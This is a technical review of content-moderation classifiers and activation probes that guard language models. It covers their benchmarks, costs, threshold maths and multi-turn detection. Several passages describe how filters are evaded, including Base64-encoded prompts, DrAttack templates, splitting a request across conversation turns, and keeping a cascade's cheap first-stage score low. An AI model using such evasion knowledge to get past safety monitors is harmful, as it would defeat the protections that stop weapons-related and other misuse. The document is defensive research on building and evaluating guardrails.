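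p₁ = P(level 1 or higher), p₂ = P(level 2), with 0 ≤ p₂ ≤ p₁ ≤ 1

An operator could use these to warn a user when only p₁ is high and block the message when p₂ is high too.

The separate safe-or-unsafe head improved F1, but it sometimes contradicts the category heads. On a Singlish benchmark, it flagged 10% of texts for which no category passed its threshold, so the operator could not tell the user why the text was flagged.

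Tan and colleagues compared the filter with six commercial and open systems. The table shows F1 scores (%) on one local benchmark, RabakBench, and four general English benchmarks.

| Benchmark | LionGuard 2 | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| RabakBench, Singlish | 88.1 | 69.6 (Amazon) |
| RabakBench, Chinese and Malay | 87.8 and 78.4, order unclear | 74.0 (Google) and 69.7 (OpenAI) |
| RabakBench, Tamil | 66.6 | 73.4 (Google) |
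| BeaverTails | 73.7 | 76.4 (Amazon) |
| SORRY-Bench | 73.7 | 62.5 (Llama Guard 3) |
| OpenAI's moderation set | 70.5 | 82.2 (Llama Guard 3) |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100.0 | 98.0 (Llama Guard 4) |

It is unclear which score is for Chinese and which is for Malay, because 87.8 is the Chinese score in one of the paper's tables and the Malay score in another. The conclusion holds either way, since no other system scored above 74.0 in either language.

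LionGuard 2's English results are weaker than they look. It scored highest on SORRY-Bench and SimpleSafetyTests, but both contain only unsafe prompts, so a filter that blocked everything would score 100. It did not score highest on either of the two benchmarks that include harmless text. On one of these, OpenAI's set, all six outside systems scored higher, and only the previous version of LionGuard scored lower.

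LionGuard 2's large lead on local text needs some qualification because its four developers also created RabakBench, using the same harm categories, while the commercial systems follow other policies. In a separate test, native speakers wrote 391 Chinese, Malay and Tamil cases meant to be difficult. LionGuard 2 led in Chinese and Malay but did poorly in Tamil, which lowered its overall F1 to 72.7, behind Microsoft's filter at 74.2.

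The classifier needed local training data to work well, even with a good general encoder. With the same encoder and network, average F1 was 80.3 when the team trained only on Singaporean comments, 45.3 when they trained only on public English collections, and 81.5 when they trained on both. The final training set has more than five times as many local comments as English texts, so the amount of data may explain part of the gap between the first two scores.

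The choice of encoder also mattered. With the same kind of network on top, OpenAI's encoder scored 88.1 on Singlish and the next best, Cohere's, scored 64.2. The row for Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B in this comparison is unreliable. Its score on the developers' own test set is 87.2, above the 77.0 for OpenAI's encoder, which is described in the text as the best. Its last three scores are also identical to Cohere's, which suggests a copying error.

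A pilot study on Singlish compared the frozen design with fine-tuning. Fine-tuning Llama Guard 3 took 16 hours on a data-centre graphics processor and gave an F1 of 89.8 on RabakBench. Training a small network on frozen OpenAI embeddings took one minute on an ordinary processor and gave 85.8. A fine-tuned open encoder, Arctic-Embed, reached only 67.3. For an organisation that retrains its filter often, the shorter training time may be worth the loss of four points. However, the filter depends on OpenAI's encoder, and the organisation would have to retrain and retest it if OpenAI changed or withdrew that encoder.

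To test how well the classifiers tolerate typos, the team made five copies of each Singlish text and added random misspellings, punctuation and changes of case. LionGuard 2's F1 fell from 87.1 to 85.6, while that of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 64.0 to 52.2. The previous LionGuard's F1 rose from 58.4 to 64.2, which is hard to explain if typos only make the task more difficult. The test also provides little evidence about deliberate evasion, because an attacker would keep the misspellings that get past the filter.

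### What the published scores measure

A filter can have an F1 close to 0.9 and still miss almost half of all attacks. Ayub and Majumdar got their best results from OpenAI embeddings and a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote. This classifier's precision, recall and F1 were all about 0.87, but its AUROC was only 0.764.

These numbers are consistent if the first three are averages over both classes, weighted by class size. Since 76.5% of the prompts are harmless, such averages mostly reflect how well the classifier recognises harmless prompts. The first three can't be for malicious prompts alone, because a classifier with 87% precision and 87% recall on malicious prompts in this data would have a false-positive rate of about 4% and therefore an AUROC of at least 0.83, which is higher than the reported value.

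The share of attacks that the classifier caught can be worked out from the published figures. Let r be recall on malicious prompts and s the share of harmless prompts that it correctly allowed. The weighted average of the two is 0.870. If the AUROC comes from the classifier's yes-or-no answers, it is their simple average:

0.235r + 0.765s = 0.870 and (r + s) / 2 = 0.764

The solution is r = 0.56 and s = 0.96. These values also reproduce the published precision, which supports this reading. The classifier probably caught about 56% of attacks and flagged about 4% of harmless prompts.

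Ayub and Majumdar concluded that their classifier beat four existing detectors, which had F1 scores between 0.709 and 0.860. Three of these detectors had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.53, recall above 0.9 and precision of about 0.76, which is the share of harmless prompts in the data. These figures are possible only if "harmless" is the positive class, so the three detectors let nearly everything through. A program that approved every prompt would also score well, with an F1 of 0.867. The difference in AUROC is better evidence for the new classifier, although training on 80% of the same collection gave that classifier an advantage.

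*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, August 2026) has higher scores but more serious problems. The team passed prompts through BGE-small, a frozen encoder with 33 million parameters, and trained seven kinds of classifier on the vectors. Logistic regression classified 94.0% of the test prompts correctly, with an AUROC of 0.984. The best classifier, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, reached 95.4% and 0.990.

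All the harmless prompts came from one collection of ordinary instructions and all the harmful ones from other collections, so a classifier can do well by recognising the style of each source. The paper's figures for false alarms also conflict. According to its text, none of the 2,000 harmless test prompts scored above 0.027. But the best classifier's precision of 95.2% at a threshold of 0.25 implies that about 124 harmless prompts scored above that threshold.

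The tests with disguised attacks are more informative. Attackers sometimes hide requests in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Reflex-Guard caught 7% of harmful prompts written this way, and all 100 after the team added a hand-written rule that finds and decodes Base64. It caught none of 60 prompts from DrAttack, a method that hides a request inside a harmless-looking template, until the team lowered the threshold from 0.25 to 0.03. The lower threshold is practical only if it doesn't cause too many false alarms, and the false-alarm figures are in doubt.

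Speed is the main reason to use such a small encoder. With logistic regression, a check took 53 milliseconds on average on a modest graphics processor, and the slowest 1% took more than 325 milliseconds. Computing the embedding took up most of the average time. The abstract's claim of 95.9% recall at 37.6 milliseconds combines the recall of one classifier with the speed of another.

Speed comparisons with larger guardrails depend heavily on the set-up. Ahmed and colleagues cite 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2 from earlier work. *RealGuard* (2026) gives 29 milliseconds for Llama Guard 3, and Zheng and colleagues measured more than 160 seconds for versions of the original Llama Guard. These models are similar in size, so a claim that an embedding filter is hundreds of times faster may mostly reflect how its developers ran the larger model.

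Even a carefully calculated score can be too high if the test texts come from the same sources as the training texts. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) measured this for detectors that use a language model's activations to identify malicious prompts. Ordinary test sets overstated accuracy by at least eight percentage points compared with tests on collections left out of training.

Repeated questions cause a similar problem. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, fine-tuned encoders to judge answers from 16 language models, all of which had received the same questions. A random split could have tested the classifier on questions it had memorised in training, so the team kept all answers to each question on the same side of the split.

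Their labels came from a majority vote of seven automated judges, which agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.23. The team also built a training set with cleaner labels by removing the disputed answers, which reduced 563,000 examples to 307,000 and raised kappa to 0.81. LionGuard 2's developers and Zheng and colleagues removed disputed or ambiguous texts too. Removing them makes sense for training, but a filter in use also has to decide borderline cases, and a test set without those cases will overstate how well the filter works.

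### Choosing a threshold

A head that gives probabilities still needs a threshold, and the usual default of 0.5 is seldom the best choice. Suppose that a missed harmful message costs M and a false alarm costs F. Allowing a message with probability p of harm has an expected cost of pM, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F. Blocking is cheaper when

p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is nine times as costly as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.1.

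This rule works only if the probabilities are accurate for real traffic, and training on balanced data makes them too high. Half of Reflex-Guard's training prompts were harmful, so the odds that a training prompt was harmful were 1 to 1. On a service where 1% of messages are harmful, the odds are 1 to 99, so the operator has to divide the odds in each score by 99. A score of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, which become 1 to 11 after the correction, a probability of about 0.08.

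Precision also falls when harm is rare, and higher recall does little to help. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 messages are harmful, and a filter has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate. It would flag 900 harmful messages and 4,950 harmless ones, for a precision of about 15%. Perfect recall at the same false-positive rate would raise precision to only about 17%.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
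| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Allowed | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 900/5,850, or 15%. To reach 50% precision with the same recall, the filter would need a false-positive rate of 0.9%. Reflex-Guard's best classifier had a precision of 95.2% on a test set in which 56% of prompts were harmful. If its recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, its precision on this traffic would be about 14%.

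A filter with low precision can still be useful if a flag leads to a second check instead of a block. In the example, a slower and more accurate model would have to examine only 6% of the messages. If it cleared 90% of the false alarms and confirmed 95% of the harmful messages, 855 harmful and 495 harmless messages would be blocked. Precision would rise to 63%, while recall would fall slightly, to 85.5%. The second model can't catch the 100 harmful messages that the first filter allowed.

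Operators can reduce the work further with two thresholds. The filter allows messages that score below the lower threshold, blocks those above the upper one and passes only the rest to the language model. In the clinic test, Broyde and Joshi passed on between 1.9% and 6.2% of texts. Together, the two models classified 99.4% to 99.7% of texts correctly, slightly better than either alone, because they made different mistakes.

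### Measuring recall on real traffic

An operator can estimate precision by having people check a sample of flagged messages. Recall is harder to measure because the missed messages are among the allowed ones. To estimate it, people have to label a random sample of all traffic and count how many of the harmful messages the filter caught.

Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, did both for the social network Bluesky, which publishes its moderation decisions. Bluesky's system combines commercial image classifiers, hand-written rules and human moderators rather than using a text-embedding filter, but the method of measurement would be the same for any filter.

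The researchers first checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful and agreed with 837 of the labels, a precision of 0.837. They then read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 to be harmful. Bluesky had labelled only 6 of the 27, a recall of 0.222. The first sample contains no missed posts, so it can't be used to estimate recall, and the second contains too few labelled posts to estimate precision usefully.

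The first sample had about the same number of posts from each of nine categories, but more than two thirds of Bluesky's labels are for pornography. The researchers agreed with every pornography label they checked, so weighting the categories by how often Bluesky uses them raises precision to about 95%. Agreement was lowest for "rude", at 51%. Most of those posts were replies, which the researchers read without the surrounding conversation.

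The recall figure is based on only 27 harmful posts, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40%. At the same rate of harmful posts, estimating recall to within five points would take up to about 14,000 random posts. The recall figure also combines two very different systems. Bluesky caught six of the ten posts in categories it mostly labels automatically. It caught none of the other 17, which were in categories such as rudeness and threats that human moderators label, usually after a user's report.

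Singh and colleagues then examined why the automatic system missed harmful posts. For each of 336 labelled image posts, they used embeddings to find the most similar unlabelled post. Human annotators judged 36 of the unlabelled posts to be harmful posts that the system had missed. In 22 of the 36, an image classifier had given a relevant category a score of at least 0.55, but below the threshold in Bluesky's published rules. In the other 14, the classifiers had given high scores only for features that no rule used. Lower thresholds would have caught the 22, but the researchers did not measure how many harmless posts those thresholds would also have flagged.

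## Can a filter reuse the protected model's own activations?

The classifiers in the previous section run a separate encoder on text that the protected language model has to process anyway. A filter can skip that step by reusing the activations the model computes while it processes a prompt and writes an answer. Anthropic built such a filter to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

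### Activations as a representation of context

A language model's attention draws on everything before the current token, including the operator's instructions and earlier messages. The question "How much should I give him?" therefore produces different activations after a message about worming tablets than after one about drugging a flatmate. A filter that reads these activations can use that context without an engineer having to add the earlier message to a separate encoder's input.

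Activations also carry information that nobody stated outright. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and another copy to rebuild the vector from the description. Some descriptions mentioned the user's gender or occupation when the conversation hinted at them. The describing copy worked from the vector, so the vector presumably held this information.

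Only someone who runs a model can read its activations, so a company that buys access to a model over the internet usually can't build a filter that reuses them. The activations at a given token also can't reflect anything that comes later in the text. Developers still need labelled examples, because the activations may contain the facts that make a request harmful without marking those facts as harmful.

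### Reading activations with a linear probe

A linear probe is the logistic regression from the previous section, applied to activations instead of a separate embedding. At token t it computes

z_t = w · a_t + b and p_t = sigmoid(z_t)

where a_t is the list of activations at that token, from one layer or from several layers joined end to end. The sum z_t is called the logit.

A filter needs one decision for the whole text, and the way it combines the tokens matters a great deal. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, compared three methods on prompts about biological weapons. One averages the activations over all tokens before applying the probe. Another scores each token separately and keeps a running average that favours recent tokens:

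s_t = 0.5 p_t + 0.5 s_{t−1}, starting from s₀ = 0

The prompt's score is the highest value of s_t. The remaining method adds a final question to the prompt, asking whether the text is harmful, and applies the probe to the last token.

Plain averaging can miss a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose a 1,000-token prompt contains a harmful passage of 10 tokens, each with a logit of 3, and the other 990 tokens each have a logit of −4. The average logit is −3.93, which gives a probability of only 0.02. The running average reaches a probability of 0.95 by the end of the harmful passage.

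The researchers compared each probe with separate classifiers from the same model family. They looked only at false-positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, because a filter with more false alarms would be hard to use. The running-average and added-question probes both performed between a classifier 2% the size of the protected model and one 9% its size. The plain-average probe did worse than the smallest classifier, which was 0.6% the size of the protected model.

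The team also tried retraining only the protected model's final layer as a classifier and reusing the rest of its computation. This worked about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size. It takes more compute than a probe because it runs an additional layer and adds a short question to the end of the prompt.

Some of the attack prompts in this comparison came from people who had been trying to get past other classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues warn that probes could do relatively worse against someone attacking them directly, partly because the probes are built into the model under attack.

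### Training a probe to judge an unfinished answer

The next version had to follow an answer as the model wrote it and stop it partway if necessary. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to score prompts and answers together. Each training example had one label for the whole exchange, but the probe had to give a score at every token, so the team made two changes to ordinary training.

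One change averages the logits over a window of M tokens:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−M+1}) / M

Without averaging the logits over several tokens, a single token with an unusually high score could get a harmless answer blocked. Take a window of four tokens with logits of −3, −3, 5 and −3. The third token alone has a probability of 0.99, but the average logit is −1, a probability of 0.27. Consistently high logits still produce a high probability. For example, 2, 3, 2 and 3 average 2.5, a probability of 0.92. The team used a window of 16 tokens, and much shorter or longer windows worked less well. In use, the filter replaces the window with a running average, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

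The other change concerns how much each token counts in the loss. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them goes on to give dangerous instructions. Their labels differ, so ordinary training pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. The team therefore gave more weight to the tokens that the probe scores as most suspicious:

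loss = Σ w_t · loss_t, where w_t = exp(z̄_t / τ) / Σ exp(z̄_s / τ)

Here loss_t is the logistic regression loss at token t, and the sum in the denominator runs over all scored tokens s. The constant τ sets how strongly the weights favour the highest scores, and the team set it to 1.

If an exchange has smoothed logits of −4, −3 and 2 at three points, the weights are 0.002, 0.007 and 0.991, so almost all the loss comes from the last point.

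| Label of the exchange | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| harmful | 2.40 | 0.16 |
| harmless | 0.73 | 2.11 |

If the exchange is harmful, the low scores at the start add almost nothing to the probe's loss. If it is harmless, the confident false alarm at the end adds nearly three times as much as it would with equal weights. This weighting suits a filter that can cut off an answer at any token, because one false alarm is enough to stop a harmless reply.

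Each change on its own improved the probe, and the two together worked best. Using all the layers also helped. The team trained on about a quarter of its data because more examples didn't improve the probe further.

### How the probe compares with a separate classifier

Once the model has computed its activations, a probe needs only one multiplication and one addition for each of them. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, that is

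2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get weapons-related information from a model. None came from people whose attempts were in the training data. For a fair comparison, the researchers set each filter's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The probe missed about 1.4% of the attempts. It did better than a small separate classifier and almost as well as one about three times that size, which the team fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5.

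However, the probe alone flagged more harmless science questions than the separate classifiers did. Equal refusal rates on WildChat don't reflect this difference because few ordinary conversations are about advanced chemistry or biology. People who often ask about these subjects, such as biologists, would notice it sooner than most other users.

### Why averaging two classifiers helps

Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier let through far fewer attacks than using either alone. Averaging the two separate classifiers helped only modestly, even though that pair takes more compute to run.

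The likely reason is that the probe makes different mistakes. If two scores have random errors of equal variance σ² and correlation ρ, the variance of their average's error is

σ²(1 + ρ) / 2

Averaging removes only 5% of the variance when the correlation is 0.9, but 25% when it is 0.5. These correlations are invented, but the team found that the probe's scores agreed less closely with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe uses activations that a much larger model has already computed from the text, while the separate classifiers learn from the text itself.

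The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the same attacks they tested on, so the published gain is somewhat larger than it would be on new attacks. Equal weights worked nearly as well for the probe paired with the Haiku classifier, so tuning the weights probably accounts for little of the gain.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade is the two-step check from the previous section, in which a cheap filter passes suspicious cases to a slower one. If the cheap filter costs c₁ per exchange, the slower one costs c₂, and a share p of exchanges goes on to the slower one, the average cost is

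cost = c₁ + p · c₂

Before it used probes, Anthropic's team built a cascade from two classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With c₂ = 1, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, which saves a little more than half the compute. The first classifier accounts for 77% of that total, so passing on fewer exchanges would save little, while replacing the first classifier with a probe removes most of the compute. If c₁ is close to zero, the total is about p · c₂.

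The saving has a price in recall. The slower filter can't recover harm that the cheap one missed, so

overall recall = r₁ × r₂

where r₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the cheap filter passes on and r₂ is the share of those that the slower one catches. If both are 95%, overall recall is about 90%. A perfect second filter would raise it only to 95%. An attacker who can reliably keep the cheap filter's score low never has to deal with the better one. Developers therefore set a low threshold on the cheap filter and accept many unnecessary second checks.

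Even so, a cascade can be more accurate than its second filter alone. Cunningham and colleagues found this in some of their 2025 tests and attributed it to the two filters making uncorrelated errors. The first filter, which uses little compute and has a low threshold, clears many harmless prompts that the larger second filter would have flagged by mistake, but few harmful ones. They thought this advantage might disappear once attackers looked for ways past the first filter.

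### The production system

Anthropic combined these ideas in a filter for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe scores every exchange while the model writes its answer. When the score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two logits:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined logit is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, a probability of 0.44. A low classifier score can outweigh a moderately high probe score, but a very high probe score still affects the result. In the 2025 cascade, the second model's score replaced the first filter's entirely.

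The team ran the system on real traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system marked 0.05% for refusal, so the classifier checked about 110 requests for every one marked. Some of the marked requests were presumably harmful, so the share of traffic refused by mistake must be below 0.05%.

The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A high-risk failure is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions about weapons. An answer counted as detailed if its detail score was at least half that of an unprotected model's answer.

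| System | Computing cost, oldest system = 100 | High-risk failures | Refused on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One full classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

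The new system uses about 40 times less compute than the single full classifier, but the cascade explains only part of the saving. Running a classifier on 5.5% of traffic instead of all of it cuts its compute by a factor of about 18. The remaining factor of about two probably comes from the newer Haiku model and more efficient software, which had already cut a full classifier's compute to a third.

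Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a public summary of the work, reports that the extra computation is about 1% of what the model itself uses, down from 23.7% for the previous generation. The table supports this, since 3.5% of 23.7% is 0.8%.

The new filter refused 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.073% for the team's own rebuilt version of the older design. Measured against the 0.38% that the same summary gives for the previous generation, the fall is almost 90%. Two of the earlier systems in the table refused less than the new one. The probe greatly reduced the compute the filter needed, but the filter refused about 14 more requests in every 100,000 than the cascade of two classifiers.

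The evidence on attacks is encouraging but limited. Anthropic ran the tests itself and paid outside participants for successful attacks. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system and found one high-risk failure in 198,000 attempts. If the new system had the same failure rate as the cascade of two classifiers, that many attempts would produce at most one failure about 48% of the time. At the oldest system's failure rate, the chance would be about 12%. The results show no obvious loss of protection from the large reduction in computation, but they can't establish that the new system is the most robust of the four.

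Paid testers may also miss what more determined attackers find. None of them found a single method that worked on all eight questions against the cascade of two classifiers, but experts outside the programme later did, with considerable effort and automated tools. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company met a goal in October 2026 to build an internal automated method that finds such attacks at least as well as all its paid testers combined. The January tests relied on people, so they were probably less demanding than tests would be now.

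Results may also be worse for other kinds of misuse. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, in its review of January 2026 papers, compares Anthropic's probes with Google DeepMind's, which read a single middle layer and check only the user's input to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tested. The review considers cyberattacks the harder problem. A filter for them has to separate attacks from ordinary security work, which often involves the same technical questions.

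### Predicting how well a probe will work

A probe trained on one model's activations doesn't work on another's, so each new model needs a new probe. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, asked whether developers can predict a probe's accuracy before they train it. They trained probes on 20 models from five families, with between 32 and a million labels.

They built six new datasets for this, because the words alone reveal the label in many public ones. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the detail that determines the label. In one pair, a person asks which printer makes convincing banknotes in the first version and convincing stage money in the second. The six tasks cover false statements, agreement with a user's false claim, breaches of a written policy, harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injection.

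Wu and Wei define a probe's error E as 1 minus its AUROC, so guessing has an error of 0.5 and a perfect probe has an error of 0. They found two regularities. With plenty of labels, the error reaches a floor that falls as a power of the model's size:

E(N) = A · N^(−α)

Here N is the number of parameters in billions. For recognising false statements with Qwen2.5 models, an all-layer probe of Anthropic's design gave A = 0.15 and α = 0.22. Doubling the model's size therefore multiplies the floor by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86.

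With fewer labels, the error lies somewhere between 0.5 and the floor. The other law describes how D labels close that gap:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N)

For the same models and task, B is 3,400. Larger models need fewer labels because of the square root of N. Half the gap closed after about 8,200 labels for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and after 240 for the 72-billion-parameter model.

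Suppose a developer has 10,000 labels and a model with 7 billion parameters. The floor is 0.15 × 7^(−0.22) = 0.098. The remaining share of the gap is 3,400 / (3,400 + 10,000 × 2.65) = 0.114. The predicted error is therefore

0.098 + (0.5 − 0.098) × 0.114 ≈ 0.144

which is an AUROC of about 0.86. The same calculation for other cases gives these errors:

| Labels | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
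|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.324 | 0.282 |
| 10,000 | 0.144 | 0.119 |
| 100,000 | 0.103 | 0.088 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.098 | 0.084 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 labels is worth the expense for the smaller model, but the next 900,000 labels reduce its error by only 0.005. The third decimal place is not very reliable, because the formula was typically off by 0.03 on the measurements used to fit it and by 0.115 at worst.

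Both laws held for the other families and tasks, but the constants differed, so a developer has to estimate them from smaller models in the same family. Wu and Wei tested this by predicting the error for the next larger model. The prediction was within 0.02 of the measured error in 72% of cases and within 0.05 in 97%. A straight line through the two largest models already tested was within 0.02 in 54% of cases. A prediction that is off by 0.02 is still considerably off when the best probes have errors of about 0.06.

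The laws also help in choosing between designs. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, a simple probe that reads one layer at the last token has 3,584 weights, while the all-layer probe has 100,352. The simple probe does better with few labels, but the all-layer probe overtakes it as the number of labels grows. Using only models of up to 14 billion parameters, Wu and Wei predicted that the two would perform equally well on the 32-billion-parameter model at 9,300 labels, and the measured figure was 9,100.

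An operator can't use these predictions to work out how many attacks a filter will miss. AUROC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but Anthropic's filter has to work at a threshold where it refuses about one request in a thousand or fewer. Two probes with the same AUROC can have very different recall at that refusal rate. Wu and Wei also used base models, which haven't yet been trained to act as assistants, and took their test examples from the same datasets as their training examples. *When Benchmarks Lie* found that activation-based detectors tend to do worse on datasets they weren't trained on.

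### How far to rely on internal monitors

Developers have a growing reason to monitor activations, because models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes this change in recent models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A monitor that reads only a model's text may miss a plan the model never writes down.

Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies how models work internally, wrote in December 2026 that the change makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations. The UK government's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) describes many of the techniques as new, with limits that researchers understand poorly.

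Lindsey and AISI discuss monitoring a model's own behaviour, which is a different task from recognising a user's request for help with weapons. Anthropic's probe for recognising such requests can let an answer through by itself, but it blocks one only with a score from the second classifier.

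## What happens when harm depends on the conversation or on a long document?

A filter that scores each message separately can approve every message in a harmful conversation. Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this conversational risk accumulation. In their definition, the conversation as a whole breaks the policy, every turn scores below the threshold τ when judged alone, and a score G that also uses the earlier turns reaches a threshold θ:

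max g(turn) < τ, but max G(turn, earlier turns) ≥ θ

For example, a user might ask about one person's employer, then their working hours, then their usual route home. Each answer may be harmless, but together they would help someone find that person.

### Following a conversation with embeddings

One way to use embeddings here is to measure how far a conversation has moved from its starting point:

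drift = 1 − cos(e₀, eₜ)

where e₀ is the embedding of the user's stated aim at the start and eₜ is the embedding of a summary of the conversation at turn t. Mishra and colleagues tested this on 240 synthetic conversations with eight user messages each, in which every harmful type had harmless counterparts on similar topics. Drift had an AUROC of 0.553, close to guessing. GPT-4o-mini, a language model that read the whole transcript, reached 1.000.

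Results varied widely around the average, depending on the type of attack. Drift separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly when users split up a forbidden request (AUROC 0.992) or gradually wore down the model's refusals (1.000). When users collected facts about a person, the AUROC was 0.000, which means that every harmless conversation drifted further than every harmful one. Drift measures changes of subject, and these users kept asking about the same person.

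Reading the whole conversation isn't always enough either. Qwen3Guard and a small version of Llama Guard 3 both received full transcripts of conversations with attacks written by people, but Qwen3Guard reached an AUROC of 0.997 and the small Llama Guard only 0.695. Mishra and colleagues trained a small network on drift and several other signals, such as how often the model refused, and it reached about 0.92. But when they left one kind of harm out of its training, its average AUROC on that kind was at most about 0.65.

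Another design keeps one embedding per turn and trains a second network to compare them. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026) built such a filter with a fine-tuned encoder in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*. This design reduces computation mainly in attention, which compares every token with every other. Encoding 24 turns of 256 tokens as one sequence takes 6,144² comparisons per layer, or about 38 million. Encoding the turns separately takes 24 × 256², or about 1.6 million, and the second network adds comparatively few.

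On 14,038 conversations, the filter had an F1 of 0.94, about 0.07 above Claude Opus 4.7. Detection became significantly worse when the team replaced the second network with an average of the turns' embeddings. An average is the same whatever order the turns come in, so it can't represent escalation. The filter cuts each turn to 256 tokens and keeps only the latest 24 turns, so it can't detect harm in the text it discards.

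A probe on the protected model's activations can use information from earlier turns without a second network. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) found that activations in three language models separated harmful from harmless conversations best when the model had received the full history, and less well when it had received only the latest message.

Some harms are visible in single exchanges, though. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports that, in an audit of chatbots used for mental health, the average score of the separate exchanges closely tracked the score of the full conversation. A language model gave those scores, and each exchange included the user's message as well as the reply.

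### Scoring an answer together with its prompt

Even in a single exchange, a filter may need to read the prompt and the answer together to recognize harm. People can disguise a request, or have the model disguise its answer, so that neither looks harmful on its own. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate filters for prompts and answers with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the prompt together with the answer so far as the model generates each batch of tokens.

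Cunningham and colleagues tested an exchange classifier that was a version of the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 fine-tuned to recognise requests for weapons information. The older system used the same kind of classifier for prompts and a smaller one that received only the answers. To make the exchange classifier, the team gave its prompt classifier the answers too, with no special training for exchanges.

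The exchange classifier had 0.9 high-risk failures per 100,000 attempts (2 in 226,000), compared with 1.9 for the separate filters (13 in 695,000), but it needed about 50% more compute. One attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight test questions, and it took 100 hours to find. Four such attacks worked on the older system, and they took an average of 27 hours to find.

The advantage is plausible but not certain. At the older system's failure rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four failures on average, with about a 21% chance of two or fewer. The two systems also guarded different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7. Cunningham and colleagues think this matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mostly on the classifier. The newer system also uses a larger model to classify the answers. They don't separate this effect from that of the added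 context, so part of the improvement may come from the model's size.

Other evidence supports watching the answer as well as the prompt. Liu, Liu and colleagues found in *TrajGuard* that a model's activations carry stronger and more stable signs of risk while it writes its answer to a jailbreak than while it processes the prompt.

### When length gives the label away

Filters for conversations need training examples that differ in harm and in little else. *CompanionSafe* (2026) describes a way to make them for companion chatbots, which play a character. If the first unsafe reply comes at turn t, the conversation through the previous reply becomes a safe example and the conversation through turn t becomes an unsafe one. Both have the same characters, topic and history, so a classifier has to learn from the last exchange. However, the unsafe example is always one exchange longer, so a classifier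 could also learn from length.

Mishra and colleagues found that in CoSafe, a public collection of 1,800 conversations, every gradual attack had three user messages and all the other conversations had only one. Counting user messages therefore separates the attacks from the rest perfectly (an AUROC of 1.0).

*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) reports the same weakness in probes for AI agents, which are language models that read emails, files and web pages while carrying out a task. The usual test compares moments when the agent has just read injected text with other moments in the same attacked runs. On this test, a classifier given only seven numbers about position and text length, and nothing from the model, had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98.

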